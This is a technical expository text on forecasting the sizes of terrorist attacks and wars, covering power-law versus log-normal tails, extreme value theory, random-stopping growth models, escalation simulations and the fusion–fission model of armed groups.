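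Weather forecasting provides some evidence that knowing the process helps with extrapolation. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, report that physical weather models do better than data-driven ones on record-breaking events, meaning events more extreme than any in the training data. But the physical models use laws of motion and heat that scientists have confirmed in many other settings, and no mechanism for terrorism has that kind of support.

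### The mechanism as a prior weight

Bayesian statistics offers a way to say how much priority a mechanism earns. Each model $i$ starts with a prior weight $\pi_i$, the probability that it is the right one before anyone looks at the recorded sizes. The data then change the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi_i L_i}{\sum_j \pi_j L_j}, \qquad p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the probability of the recorded sizes under model $i$, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters, and $p_i$ is that model's estimate for the large event. The mechanism enters through $\pi_i$ and the fit through $L_i$. Clauset and Woodard did not do this calculation because they thought a Bayesian approach would be inconsistent with the rest of their method. It is still useful for seeing how much the argument could change the answer.

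For an attack the size of 9/11 between 1968 and 2007, the estimates were 0.299 from the power law, 0.187 from the stretched exponential and 0.112 from the log-normal. The tests found no significant difference in fit, so as a simplification let the three $L_i$ be equal. The final weights are then the same as the prior weights. Equal weights give

$$p = \frac{0.299+0.187+0.112}{3} \approx 0.199$$

Let $q$ be the probability that one of the published mechanisms is correct and leads to a power law. If none is correct, the analyst has no reason to prefer any curve and returns to equal weights. The power law's weight is then $q + (1-q)/3$, and the combined estimate is $0.299\,q + 0.199\,(1-q)$.

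| Probability $q$ that a published mechanism is correct | Weight on the power law | Chance of an attack with 2,749+ deaths | Power law's contribution to the chance of 27,490+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.199 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.209 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.249 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.289 | 1.4% |

For the 9/11 question, the mechanism makes little difference. Going from no confidence in the published mechanisms to even odds raises the estimate by only 0.05, about a quarter of the width of the power law's 90 percent interval. The estimate stays between 0.112 and 0.299 for any choice of weights.

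The last column covers an attack ten times as deadly as 9/11. With α = 2.4 and 994 tail attacks, the power law alone gives such an attack a probability of about 1.5 percent. The other two curves fall off faster, so for larger attacks the weighted forecast approaches the power law's estimate multiplied by the power law's weight. An analyst may be unsure whether the mechanism justifies giving the power law a weight of one third or two thirds. The choice matters little for 9/11, but it changes the forecast by up to a factor of two for much larger attacks.

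The choice of models can matter more than their weights, because prior weights only divide belief among the models on the list. If the list had included the generalized Pareto fit above 100 deaths, which puts the chance of a 9/11-sized attack near zero, equal weights over the four models would have given a chance of 0.15. The four are not strictly comparable, though, because that fit uses a different threshold.

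### How much a published mechanism is worth

Published work does not reliably show which curves have mechanisms. The log-normal has one of the best-known mechanisms in statistics, repeated multiplication. If a size is the product of many independent random factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, that sum is approximately normal if no term dominates, so the size is approximately log-normal.

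Step 4 therefore describes the literature on terrorism in 2013. Researchers had plotted attack sizes, seen a roughly straight line and looked for mechanisms that would produce one. Someone might well have published a mechanism for the power law even if the true distribution had been log-normal.

Suppose the chance that someone would publish a plausible mechanism is 90 percent if attack sizes really follow a power law and 60 percent if they only appear to. These numbers are invented, but only their ratio, 1.5, affects the result. If the models start with equal weights, Bayes' rule raises the power law's weight from 33 to 43 percent and the estimate for 9/11 from 0.199 to 0.214. Suppose instead that the mechanism correctly predicts something other than death tolls. If the chance of such a success is 90 percent when the power law is right and 10 percent when it is not, the weight rises from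 33 to 82 percent.

A plausible story is also easy to invent. The death toll of a bombing is roughly the number of bombs, times the area each one reaches, times the number of people per square metre, times the share of those people who die. This is hard to dispute, and it leads to almost any tail:

- If many such factors multiply together and none dominates, the toll is roughly log-normal.
- If the toll is the product of just three factors with exponential tails, its far tail is close to a stretched exponential with β = 1/3.
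- If one factor, perhaps the size of the crowd, follows a power law and the others vary much less, the toll follows a power law with the same exponent.
- If every factor has a maximum, so does the toll.

A mechanism is a reason to prefer one curve only if it is specific enough to rule out the others. The derivation of the log-normal from a product of many factors is least reliable in the tail, which is the part being extrapolated, because the central limit theorem is most accurate near the middle of a distribution. A product of ten positive factors that never exceed 3 can look log-normal over most of its range, but it can't exceed 59,049. The shape of the tail depends on the tails of the individual factors, which the mechanism doesn't specify.

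Clauset and Woodard also argue for the power law because it is simple, and this argument needs no mechanism. In the Bayesian version, simplicity affects the result through $L_i$. A flexible model spreads its predictions over many possible records, so it usually gives less probability to the one that occurred, unless its extra freedom was needed. But an exponential tail is just as simple, with one free parameter above the threshold, so simplicity alone does not favour a heavy tail. The two arguments can also conflict. A realistic mechanism for bombings would include a limit on the size of the crowd, and the tapered Pareto that represents such a limit has one more parameter than the power law.

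### A theorem in place of a mechanism

Clauset and Woodard say that without mechanisms there is little theoretical reason to favour one tail model over another. Extreme value theory offers such a reason. Coles presents it as what statisticians use when they lack an empirical or physical basis for extrapolating. The theorem behind the GPD is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the 1970s. Let $u$ be the threshold, $u^*$ the largest possible size (which may be infinite) and $\sigma(u)$ a scale that can change with the threshold. For a very broad class of distributions,

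$$\lim_{u \to u^*} \Pr\left(\frac{X-u}{\sigma(u)} > y \;\middle|\; X > u\right) = (1+\xi y)^{-1/\xi}$$

The right-hand side is the exceedance probability of a GPD with scale 1. Engelke and colleagues compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, because the limit has a simple form whatever the details of the original distribution.

The main assumption is that the distribution of rescaled excesses converges to a limit as the threshold rises. Most well-known distributions meet this condition, but some do not. One exception is the distribution of a size that starts at 1 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, until the first tails. On logarithmic axes, its exceedance probability is a staircase whose steps stay the same size at every scale, so there is no limit. Coles describes the practical assumption as a process smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. A new type of weapon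 that appears only in the largest attacks could violate it.

The simplest version of the theory also assumes that events are independent, but this assumption can be relaxed. Coles shows that the largest value still follows the same family of distributions, though with different parameters, if the series' statistical properties stay constant over time and extreme events far apart are nearly independent. In one of his examples, the largest values come in pairs, and the maximum of 1,000 observations behaves roughly like the maximum of 500 independent ones. A change in the process itself is more serious than dependence, because the old record may contain little information about the new tail.

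The theorem gives the power law some support even without a mechanism, because a GPD with positive ξ approaches a power law. But the theorem doesn't determine ξ, which the analyst has to estimate, usually from few events. Coles fits a GPD to 48 years of daily rainfall, using the 152 days with more than 30 millimetres. The 95 percent interval is 0.02 to 0.42 for ξ, and 82 to 186 millimetres for the level that daily rainfall should exceed about once in a hundred years, a period only about twice as long as the record.

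The theorem also does not show how high the threshold must be. The log-normal, for example, has a limiting ξ of zero but approaches it slowly. Let $h(x) = p(x)/P(x)$, the density divided by the exceedance probability. For a GPD, $1/h(x)$ is a straight line with slope ξ, so for any other distribution, the slope of $1/h(x)$ at the threshold gives the ξ that best describes the tail just above it. For a log-normal with σ = 2, this local ξ is 0.69 at the threshold that only 1 event in 44 exceeds. It is still 0.52 at 1 in 740, 0.42 at 1 in 32,000 and 0.35 at 1 in 3.5 million. An analyst with any realistic record would see a heavy tail that looks like a power law, although the true limit is not one.

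The next table shows how this affects extrapolation by comparing that log-normal with a GPD that has the same local shape and scale at the 1-in-44 threshold.

| Event size relative to the threshold | True chance that a tail event is this large | Chance under the GPD | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 28 | 1 in 22 | 1.3 times |
| 100 times | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 610 | 4.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 52 times |

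At ten times the threshold, the error is small enough to escape notice in a record of a hundred tail events. At a thousand times, the estimate is useless. The theorem is still true, because it describes what happens as the threshold rises. A forecaster does something different, keeping the threshold fixed and moving the target outwards. (With a threshold of 10 deaths, 9/11 was at 275 times the threshold.)

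Hall and Weissman (1997), in *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities*, point out that analysts assume the approximation improves further out but do not know how accurate it is. Later work has found conditions under which the extrapolation error vanishes as the sample grows. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* reports that for a standard estimator the error behaves the same way across all tails with a power-law limit. For an estimator designed for tails with ξ = 0, the conditions divide such tails into three groups. *On the extrapolation limits of extreme-value theory for risk management* also studies the ξ = 0 case and finds that the distribution can greatly limit how far one can extrapolate. To use these results, an analyst must first solve the original problem of identifying which kind of tail the data come from.

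Coles concedes that extrapolation takes "a leap of faith" even when a theorem supports it. He argues that people need estimates for unobserved levels anyway, and that a method with some rationale is better than one with none. Reich and Porter, who used the GPD to argue that 9/11 was an outlier, also quote a warning that such extrapolation "requires an act of faith" in the model.

### Why every extrapolation needs an assumption

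A better statistical method cannot remove this dependence on assumptions. In *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail*, Beirlant and Devroye (1999) asked whether any method could learn the distribution of the largest of $n$ independent observations from the observations themselves. They proved that every method fails for some distribution, even when only mathematically smooth distributions with a single peak are allowed.

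Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved a related result, that no method can estimate the chance of the next event exceeding the largest so far with a small percentage error for every distribution, however long the record. If sizes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this chance averages $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ events, whatever the distribution, because each of the $n+1$ events is equally likely to be the largest. But the chance given a particular record may be well above or below that average, depending on whether the largest event so far is unusually small or large for its distribution.

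They first prove the result for whole-number sizes, where the target is the chance of seeing a value that has not yet occurred. The proof starts from a distribution with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Beyond a certain point, they split each probability between two neighbouring values, giving one a quarter of it and the other three quarters. They choose separately for each pair which value gets the larger share, which creates a large family of similar distributions.

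Suppose a record contains every value up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it. Two distributions that divide the probability within that pair differently can both produce this record. Any method must give the same estimate in both cases because it has only the record to work with. But the true probability of the unseen values is 1.4 times as large under one distribution as under the other, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. The same problem arises at later pairs when the record is longer. For sizes on a continuous scale, Mossel and Ohannessian sketch the same argument with an exponential distribution, shifting probability between neighbouring blocks.

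The failure guaranteed by their proof is small. The estimate is off by more than 0.01 percent with a probability of more than 0.01 percent, though they did not try to find the largest values for which the result holds. The theorem shows that no method comes with a guarantee for all distributions, not that practical estimates are bad. Forecasters also usually have a harder target than beating the record by any margin, because they are concerned with an event several times larger than the record.

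Restricting the possible distributions can make the probability of unseen values learnable. If the analyst knows that each value's probability is a constant fraction of the one before, one parameter describes the whole distribution, and Mossel and Ohannessian prove that a simple estimate of it is enough. They also cite proofs that a standard estimator works for distributions with roughly power-law tails. But a method that assumes only that the data come from their family of unevenly divided distributions still fails, even though the family's members are very alike.

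Researchers cannot establish from the record alone that a restriction on the tail holds beyond the largest recorded event. Extreme value theory restricts the tail by assuming that it becomes regular, while a mechanism restricts it by describing how events grow. Researchers can check a mechanism against evidence other than event sizes, but they can check the regularity of an unobserved tail only by waiting for larger events.

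## Random growth, random stopping and the escalation of wars

A war's death toll may grow by a percentage rather than by a fixed number. A large war can draw in more soldiers, money and allies than a small one, so a toll of a million may double in a year just as a toll of ten thousand may. This kind of growth can produce either a log-normal or a power-law distribution of war sizes, depending largely on when the growth stops.

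### Growth for a fixed time

Suppose a conflict starts with $X_0$ deaths and each year an independent random factor $Z$ multiplies the toll. After $n$ years the toll is $X_n = X_0\,Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$, which is roughly log-normal when $n$ is large. If $\ln Z$ has standard deviation $s$, then $\ln X_n$ has standard deviation $\sigma = s\sqrt{n}$, which grows with time.

For a quantity that doubles or halves each year with equal probability, σ is 1.4 after four years and 2.8 after sixteen. The curve widens with time and looks straighter on logarithmic axes, but it stays log-normal if every case has grown for the same number of years. Wars vary in length, which changes the tail of the distribution of their sizes.

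### Random stopping

Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, showed that exponential growth stopped at a random time leads to a power law. In the simplest version, the size grows steadily at rate μ from the threshold, so $X(t) = x_{\min}e^{\mu t}$. The process stops at a constant rate ν, so the chance that it is still running at time $t$ is $e^{-\nu t}$. It needs $\ln(x/x_{\min})/\mu$ years to reach size $x$, and the chance of lasting that long is

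$$P(x) = \exp\left[-\nu\,\frac{\ln(x/x_{\min})}{\mu}\right] = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\nu/\mu}$$

This is a power law with

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\nu}{\mu}$$

Each tenfold increase takes the same amount of time, so the same share of cases stops during each one.

If a war's death toll doubles every year, then μ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the interstate war exponent of 1.53 requires a stopping rate of 0.53 × 0.69 ≈ 0.37 a year. About 31 percent of the remaining wars would end each year. A war would need 11.2 years to grow from the threshold of 7,061 deaths to the size of the Second World War, and about 1 in 60 would last that long. The record has one war of that size among the 51 in the tail. This agreement is not evidence for the process, because the stopping rate was calculated from the fitted exponent. The assumed growth is also too slow for the Second World War, which lasted about six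 years and whose toll would have had to grow about 3.6-fold a year.

The exponent depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Wars that grow tenfold a year and stop at a rate of 1.22 would have the same distribution of sizes as wars that double yearly and stop at a rate of 0.37. The faster-growing wars would last less than ten months on average. Death tolls alone therefore can't show how fast wars grow. Changing only one rate, however, alters the tail. If wars double yearly, raising the stopping rate from 0.37 to 0.5 would raise α to 1.72 and reduce the share of tail wars at least a thousand times the threshold from about 1 in 39 to about 1 in 150.

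The same process can be described in deaths instead of years. If every further death has the same chance of being a war's last, sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has far too few large wars. If the toll grows exponentially, a large war reaches its next hundred deaths sooner than a small one, so it has less time to stop. With α = 1.53, a war with 10,000 deaths has about a 0.5 percent chance of ending within the next 100 deaths, while a war with a million deaths has about a 0.005 percent chance. Pinker (2011), in *The better angels of our nature*, suggests that something similar happens in wars of attrition, where a second exponential process could turn an exponential distribution of sizes into a power law.

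Growth does not have to be steady. Reed and Hughes also considered a process in which a random factor $Z$ multiplies the size at each step and the process stops with the same probability $p$ each time. If $Z$ is sometimes above 1 and its distribution is not too heavy-tailed, the upper tail is a power law whose exponent solves

$$E\left[Z^{\,\alpha-1}\right] = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

where $E$ denotes the average. The only difference from the log-normal case is that the number of steps is now random. A few cases run for much longer than the rest, and they supply the largest sizes.

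This works even if increases and decreases are equally likely. Suppose a war's yearly deaths double or halve with equal probability. Its total deaths then have the same tail exponent as its yearly deaths. To produce α = 1.53, the war must have a 6.4 percent chance of ending each year, so the average war would last about 16 years. But interstate wars since 1946 have lasted 2.1 years on average, according to the Correlates of War figures that Clauset, Walter and colleagues cite. For wars that short to produce the same exponent, yearly deaths would have to be multiplied or divided by about 11 each year.

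The power law also depends on the stopping rate being constant. If the rate rises in proportion to a war's age, steady growth produces a tail that falls off like a log-normal's. If the rate keeps falling towards zero, the tail is heavier than any power law. For civil wars, Clauset, Walter and colleagues estimate a stopping rate of 0.57 a year in the first four years and 0.09 a year after that. If civil wars also doubled in size every year, α would be 1.82 for the shorter ones and 1.13 for the longer ones, and enormous civil wars would be common. They are rare, so civil wars can't simply keep growing until they end.

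Reed and Hughes's mechanism has support outside conflict. If sizes can fall as well as rise, the process also produces a power law among the smallest sizes. Reed and Hughes found this pattern in American incomes and in the populations of 19,399 places in the United States, where researchers had not previously recognised it. Growth does not have to stop in those cases. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, the time that people have spent earning follows an exponential distribution, so a survey records their incomes after different lengths of growth. The lower tail is useful evidence because the mechanism was meant to explain the upper tail. The same check is difficult for wars because the Correlates of War list omits wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths.

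### A ceiling on growth

None of these derivations limits how large an event can become. Suppose instead that growth slows as the size approaches a ceiling $M$, perhaps because a country runs out of soldiers. A standard model of this is logistic growth, in which the growth rate at size $x$ is $\mu(1-x/M)$. If the ceiling is far above the threshold, the exceedance probability becomes

$$P(x) \approx \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\nu/\mu}\left(1-\frac{x}{M}\right)^{\nu/\mu}$$

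With ν/μ = 0.53, the ceiling $M$ lowers the chance of an event reaching a tenth of $M$ by only 5 percent, and the chance of it reaching half of $M$ by 31 percent. A record whose largest events are a tenth of the ceiling would therefore look like a pure power law, even though events more than ten times larger were impossible.

A more abrupt ceiling would leave even less evidence. If growth continued without slowing until it reached $M$ and then stopped, the probabilities of sizes below $M$ would not change.

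### Planning and policing in terrorism

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used random stopping to explain the sizes of terrorist attacks. They had first tried an existing regression model that predicted the number of attacks in a country from its political system, income, past attacks and other characteristics. When they refitted it to deaths per attack, its highest prediction was under 10, far below the toll of 9/11.

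In their alternative model, an attack's potential death toll grows exponentially while the plotters prepare. They assume that more planning is more productive when a plot is already well developed. At each major step, however, the state may arrest or kill the plotters, or they may give up. The chance that a plot survives therefore falls exponentially with planning time, and

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\text{rate of elimination}}{\text{rate of growth in potential severity}}$$

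Their printed formula swaps the two rates, which does not fit their description of the process. The corrected formula still leads to their conclusion that α is a little above 2 if states and terrorists are about equally matched but states have a slight advantage.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated α = 2.38 from their data above a threshold of 12 deaths, so elimination would have to be 1.38 times as fast as growth. They note that planning for 9/11 reportedly began in 1996. If five years of planning raised its potential toll from 12 to 2,749 deaths, the toll roughly tripled each year. Under the model, 78 percent of such plots would then fail each year, and only about 1 in 1,800 would survive for five years. Records of foiled plots could be used to test those figures, but Clauset, Young and Gleditsch did not estimate the growth or elimination rate from such records.

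They did give examples that fit the idea, such as the attempted bombings in London on 21 July 2005. They describe these as a hurried copy of the attacks two weeks earlier, and none of the four main charges exploded. The model also allows the exponent to differ between weapons and between richer and poorer countries, as they had found in the data. This flexibility makes the model easier to reconcile with the record, but it also means the model predicts no particular exponent unless someone measures the rates.

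They also assumed that potential severity grows only "up to some finite limit" set by the weapon, the target or the available resources. The limit is realistic, but it weakens the case for extrapolating a power law to attacks much larger than 9/11, because the mechanism supports a power law only below the limit and they did not estimate the limit.

In 2010 the physicist Alvin Saperstein criticised this explanation and another. His article *A Comment on the Power Law Relation Between Frequency and Severity* (Saperstein, 2010) dealt with a model of terrorist groups that merge and break up. Another article, published that October, dealt with the planning model. He accepted that 9/11 probably took long preparation, but saw little evidence that a suicide bombing that kills fifty people in a market needs much more planning than an attack on a patrol that kills a few bystanders. He also argued that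 the authorities put more effort into preventing frequent small attacks in combat zones than into preventing rare, very large ones elsewhere. He concluded that the model's success was "just fortuitous".

His first objection is serious. About 96 percent of the attacks above the ten-death threshold, excluding 9/11, killed no more than 100 people. If planning time makes little difference in that range, the mechanism doesn't explain most of the data that made the power law look plausible. His second objection is weaker, because the model doesn't require the authorities to concentrate on large attacks. A constant risk of discovery is enough, since longer plots are exposed to it for longer.

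The model's originators replied to his journal article in *A Novel Explanation of the Power-Law Form* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2010), to correct what they called "a few small mistakes". In a blog post the same year, *On the frequency of severe terrorist attacks; redux*, Clauset acknowledged the broader difficulty that models borrowed from physics treat terrorists as if they blindly followed mechanical laws, while economists usually treat them as strategic. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between. For example, strategic plotters might attack early when they think the police are close, so the stopping rate would no longer be constant.

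### How yearly deaths change during a war

Researchers can observe the growth of wars directly in yearly death counts. Clauset, Walter and colleagues used these counts to study whether some wars become so large because they begin with intense fighting, last a long time or escalate along the way. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

Their yearly counts come from the PRIO Battle Deaths data for 1946 to 2008. They used 299 series for civil wars, including those with foreign intervention, covering 1,714 years of fighting, and 22 series for interstate wars, covering 119 years. A year counts only if it has at least 25 battle deaths, and a gap of two years or more splits a conflict into separate series.

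A war's duration alone does not explain its size well. The war between the Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 but had killed only about 650 people. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949. Duration accounts for 15 percent of the variation in the logarithm of size when civil and interstate wars are pooled. Pooling makes the relationship look weaker than it is, because civil wars tend to be longer and smaller. Duration accounts for 30 percent of the variation among civil wars alone and 45 percent among interstate wars alone.

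The study's main measure is the escalation factor, one year's battle deaths divided by the previous year's. In Guatemala's civil war, deaths jumped from about 2,000 a year to 10,000 in the early 1980s, a factor of 5 if the jump happened from one year to the next. In Afghanistan, annual deaths fell from about 30,000 to about 5,000 after Soviet forces withdrew, a factor of about 1/6.

There are 1,415 such factors for civil wars. In 44 percent of cases the factor is exactly 1, mostly because the compilers had only a multi-year total for many wars and divided it equally among the years. The remaining factors are spread symmetrically around 1 on a logarithmic scale, so deaths are about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Clauset, Walter and colleagues fit a double Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail on each side. They report its exponent as 2.0 in one place and 2.1 in another,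 with an uncertainty of 0.1.

Each further year of war carries about a 10 percent risk that deaths will at least double, and about a 1 percent risk that they will rise tenfold or more. With an exponent of 2.1, a hundredfold rise is about 13 times rarer than a tenfold one. Average deaths can increase sharply even if rises and falls are equally likely. If a war with 1,000 deaths in one year has an equal chance of a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall, the average for the next year is 5,050.

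Clauset, Walter and colleagues see this symmetry as a challenge to theories in which fighting reveals each side's strength and so makes a settlement easier, because those theories suggest that wars should tend to de-escalate. But the data include an escalation factor only when a war continues for another year, so a settlement appears as a shorter war rather than as a fall in deaths. This weakens the symmetry as evidence against those theories.

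### Why large civil wars tend to shrink

The pattern changes when the factors are grouped by the current level of fighting. Civil wars with fewer than about 500 deaths in a year tend to escalate. Clauset, Walter and colleagues attribute this to the 25-death minimum for inclusion, because a small war that becomes much smaller drops out of the data. Above 500 deaths, civil wars tend to de-escalate, and this tendency, which the minimum does not explain, grows with the logarithm of the yearly toll.

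They suggest several reasons. A civil war draws on the population of one country, and rebels usually can't tax or conscript people as a state can. War weariness or international pressure may also contribute. If rebel capacity is the main limit, civil wars in which the rebels operate much like a state, as in the American and Chinese civil wars, should escalate more easily. Foreign support should have a similar effect. They cite Greece, where a civil war with extensive outside support killed 154,000 people out of a population of 7.4 million.

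Part of the decline may come from errors in the data. If a source overstates deaths in one year, the next escalation factor will be too low, and the highest recorded tolls are the most likely to be overstated. Timing may also inflate the first escalation factor, which has a geometric mean of 1.25, compared with 0.85 for the second. A war that begins in October has only three months of fighting in its first calendar year, so its second year will usually show more deaths even if the fighting hasn't intensified.

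Interstate wars show no such tendency above 500 deaths a year. Clauset, Walter and colleagues expected this, because states can mobilise far more resources and their wars can spread to allies and neighbours. But they had only 97 escalation factors from 18 interstate series, so they could easily have missed a moderate tendency. The data also begin in 1946, so they include no world wars. The finding that interstate wars are equally likely to escalate at any size therefore has no direct support at the sizes that matter most for extrapolation.

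### Simulating civil wars

To see whether escalation explains the distribution of war sizes, Clauset, Walter and colleagues simulated civil wars in three steps:

1. Draw a duration at random from those of past civil wars.
2. Draw the first year's deaths at random from the first years of past civil wars.
3. For each later year, draw an escalation factor from past years with a similar level of fighting, and multiply the current year's deaths by it. They sorted the past years into four groups, divided at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

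The war's size is the sum of its yearly deaths. A four-year war that began with 300 deaths and drew the factors 1, 4 and 0.5 would have 300, 300, 1,200 and 600 deaths, or 2,400 in all. A comparison version without escalation multiplies the first year's deaths by the duration, so the same war would have 1,200 deaths.

They plotted 50 sets of simulated wars from each version against the historical record. The version without escalation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and its wars were too small for their durations. The version with escalation closely matched the whole range of sizes and the way size increases with duration.

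The match is informative because the model has no parameters to tune. The simulation does reuse pieces of the same wars whose sizes it reproduces, but it breaks up their order, so it could have failed if, for example, wars that escalated in one year were much more likely to escalate again in the next. Its success suggests that the current level of fighting carries most of the information needed to reproduce the distribution of war sizes.

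The case against the model without escalation is less clear for the largest civil wars. In the results section, Clauset, Walter and colleagues report that the model produces about the right number of these wars. They consider this agreement mislading because the model leaves out the tendency of large civil wars to de-escalate. In the discussion section, however, they write that a model without escalation "fails to reproduce the largest civil wars". Their results support only the narrower claim that escalation is needed to reproduce medium-sized civil wars and the relationship between size and duration.

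### Simulating interstate wars

The 22 interstate series were too few to build a model in the same way, so Clauset, Walter and colleagues adapted the civil-war model and compared six variants of it with the sizes of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. In the variants with escalation, the factors no longer depend on the level of fighting, so a very large war is as likely to escalate as a small one.

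| Variant | First-year deaths | Duration | Yearly change | Match to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total deaths in a one-year interstate war | Interstate | None | Too few large wars |
| 2 | Civil-war value times 20 | Interstate | One escalation factor | Slightly too few of the very largest |
| 3 | Civil-war value times 20 | Interstate | Two factors, or one factor squared | Close |
| 4 | Civil-war value times 20 | Civil | One escalation factor | Wars too large |
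| 5 | Civil-war value times 20 | Interstate | Three factors | Close |
| 6 | Civil-war value times 20 | Interstate | One factor from a smooth double Pareto | Close |

This is weaker evidence than the civil-war result, because the model now contains adjustable choices. The multiplier of 20 represents the greater initial intensity of interstate wars and shifts all sizes upwards. Using two factors a year instead of one makes the largest wars more common. Clauset, Walter and colleagues interpret the better match of variant 3 as a sign that interstate wars may escalate faster.

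Variant 6 uses only one factor a year but leaves out the excess of cases in which deaths stay exactly the same, and it matches the record about as well as variant 3. Deaths change in 56 percent of years with one draw from the original data and in about 81 percent with two. Another possible explanation is therefore that the second draw makes up for the compilers' practice of spreading totals evenly across years, and interstate wars may not escalate any faster than civil wars.

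The preprint's main text and appendix also describe variant 3 differently. The main text uses two separate escalation factors for each step, while the appendix squares a single factor. Squaring produces more extreme changes because a large factor is multiplied by itself, whereas two separate draws often partly cancel.

Reed and Hughes's equation gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The calculation assumes that wars last 2.1 years on average and stop with a constant probability, and that escalation factors follow the fitted distribution with an exponent of 2.1. One factor a year gives a war-size exponent of about 1.87, two separate factors give about 1.70, and one squared factor gives about 1.43. The estimate from the historical record is 1.53. About 1 in 130 tail wars would be at least a thousand times the threshold with two separate factors, compared with about 1 in 20 with one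 squared factor.

These figures ignore the spread in first-year deaths and assume no upper limit on duration, so the simulations may not match them exactly. Still, the data on yearly deaths do not settle a choice that changes the frequency of very large wars about sixfold.

The model also sets no maximum number of deaths for a year or a war, only a minimum, so a long enough run of escalation could produce more deaths than there are people alive. This is a problem for any attempt to apply the model to wars of extinction, though not for reproducing most past wars.

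### Forecasts for civil wars

Clauset, Walter and colleagues also used the civil-war model to forecast hypothetical wars that begin in 2025 or 2060 in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. They drew first-year deaths as a share of the population from past civil wars, multiplied that share by the country's projected population and then ran the model. The most common outcome was around 50,000 battle deaths in China and India and around 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria, but most forecasts for each country ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 deaths.

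Much of this uncertainty, which they attribute to escalation, is already present in the first year. A typical past civil war killed about 19 people per million in its first year. According to the log-normal curve they fitted, the middle 90 percent of first-year death rates span a factor of about 3,000, which is wider than the thousandfold range in the final forecasts. Better knowledge of escalation alone would therefore not make these forecasts precise.

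The difference between countries also depends on the questionable assumption that first-year deaths are proportional to population. Clauset, Walter and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two in past civil wars, so the higher forecasts for China and India result from their assumption rather than from evidence that civil wars start out larger in populous countries.

Their forecasts for three wars under way in 2008, in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar, avoid this problem because they start from the actual deaths in that year. The uncertainty comes from how much each war will escalate and how long it will last. With a stopping rate of 0.09 a year, a civil war that has passed its fourth year lasts another 11 years on average. The forecasts were again very broad. The preprint does not compare them with the deaths recorded since 2008.

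### How far escalation explains Richardson's law

In the preprint, Clauset and colleagues called escalation "both a necessary and sufficient explanation" for how wars become large. In the published abstract, they still describe escalation as the primary mechanism behind large conflicts, but they more cautiously call escalation that does not depend on a war's size "a plausible mechanism for Richardson's law". The evidence fits the later wording better. The simulations show that escalation can produce roughly the right sizes, but the failure of one model without escalation does not rule out every other explanation.

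The model explains extreme differences in the size of wars partly by assuming extreme changes from one year to the next, because its escalation factors are heavy-tailed. Compounding those changes makes the tail heavier, lowering the exponent from 2.1 for a single factor to a calculated 1.87 or less. But an interstate war of average length has only about one change between years, so moderate increases have little time to compound. Much of the tail must therefore come from single large jumps or from wars that were already very deadly in their first year.

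The model takes both from historical data without explaining them. Clauset, Walter and colleagues acknowledge this for first-year deaths and suggest that data on individual battles could show how escalation unfolds within a year. They also mention that alliances turned the crisis of 1914 into a war across much of Europe. Such escalation depends on how fighting spreads between countries, but a model that only multiplies yearly deaths does not represent countries.

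## Armed groups that merge and break up

The fusion–fission model treats an insurgency as a collection of armed groups that keep merging and breaking up, and it assumes that the death toll of an attack depends on the size of the group that carries it out. The model applies to single attacks and clashes within a conflict, whose exponent is often near 2.5, and only indirectly to whole wars, whose exponent is nearer 1.5. The physicist Neil Johnson, the economist Michael Spagat and several co-authors posted a first version in 2005. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* (Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, 2006) gives the full derivation.

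### How the model works

Johnson and colleagues adapted the model from one of herding among traders in financial markets. An insurgent force has $N$ fighters, a number that changes slowly if at all. Each step of the model works as follows:

1. Pick a fighter at random, which also picks that fighter's group. A group of 50 is therefore 50 times as likely to come up as a lone fighter.
2. With a small probability $f$, break the group up completely, so that every member is alone.
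3. Otherwise, pick a second fighter at random and merge the two groups.

The argument is that large groups are selected more often because they meet the enemy more often and the enemy looks harder for them. Contact between groups is also risky, so it is more worthwhile when the groups are large.

Let $n_k$ be the average number of groups with $k$ fighters. For groups of two or more, it changes at the rate

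$$\frac{dn_k}{dt} = \frac{1-f}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} j\,n_j\,(k-j)\,n_{k-j} \;-\; \frac{2(1-f)\,k\,n_k}{N} \;-\; \frac{f\,k\,n_k}{N}$$

The first term counts mergers that create a group of size $k$, such as groups of 5 and 6 forming a group of 11. The second counts groups of size $k$ that merge into larger ones, with a factor of 2 because a group can be picked first or second. The last term counts breakups.

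After a long time, gains and losses balance and the rate is zero. The equation becomes simpler in terms of $g_k = k\,n_k/N$, the share of all fighters who belong to groups of size $k$:

$$(2-f)\,g_k = (1-f)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} g_j\,g_{k-j}$$

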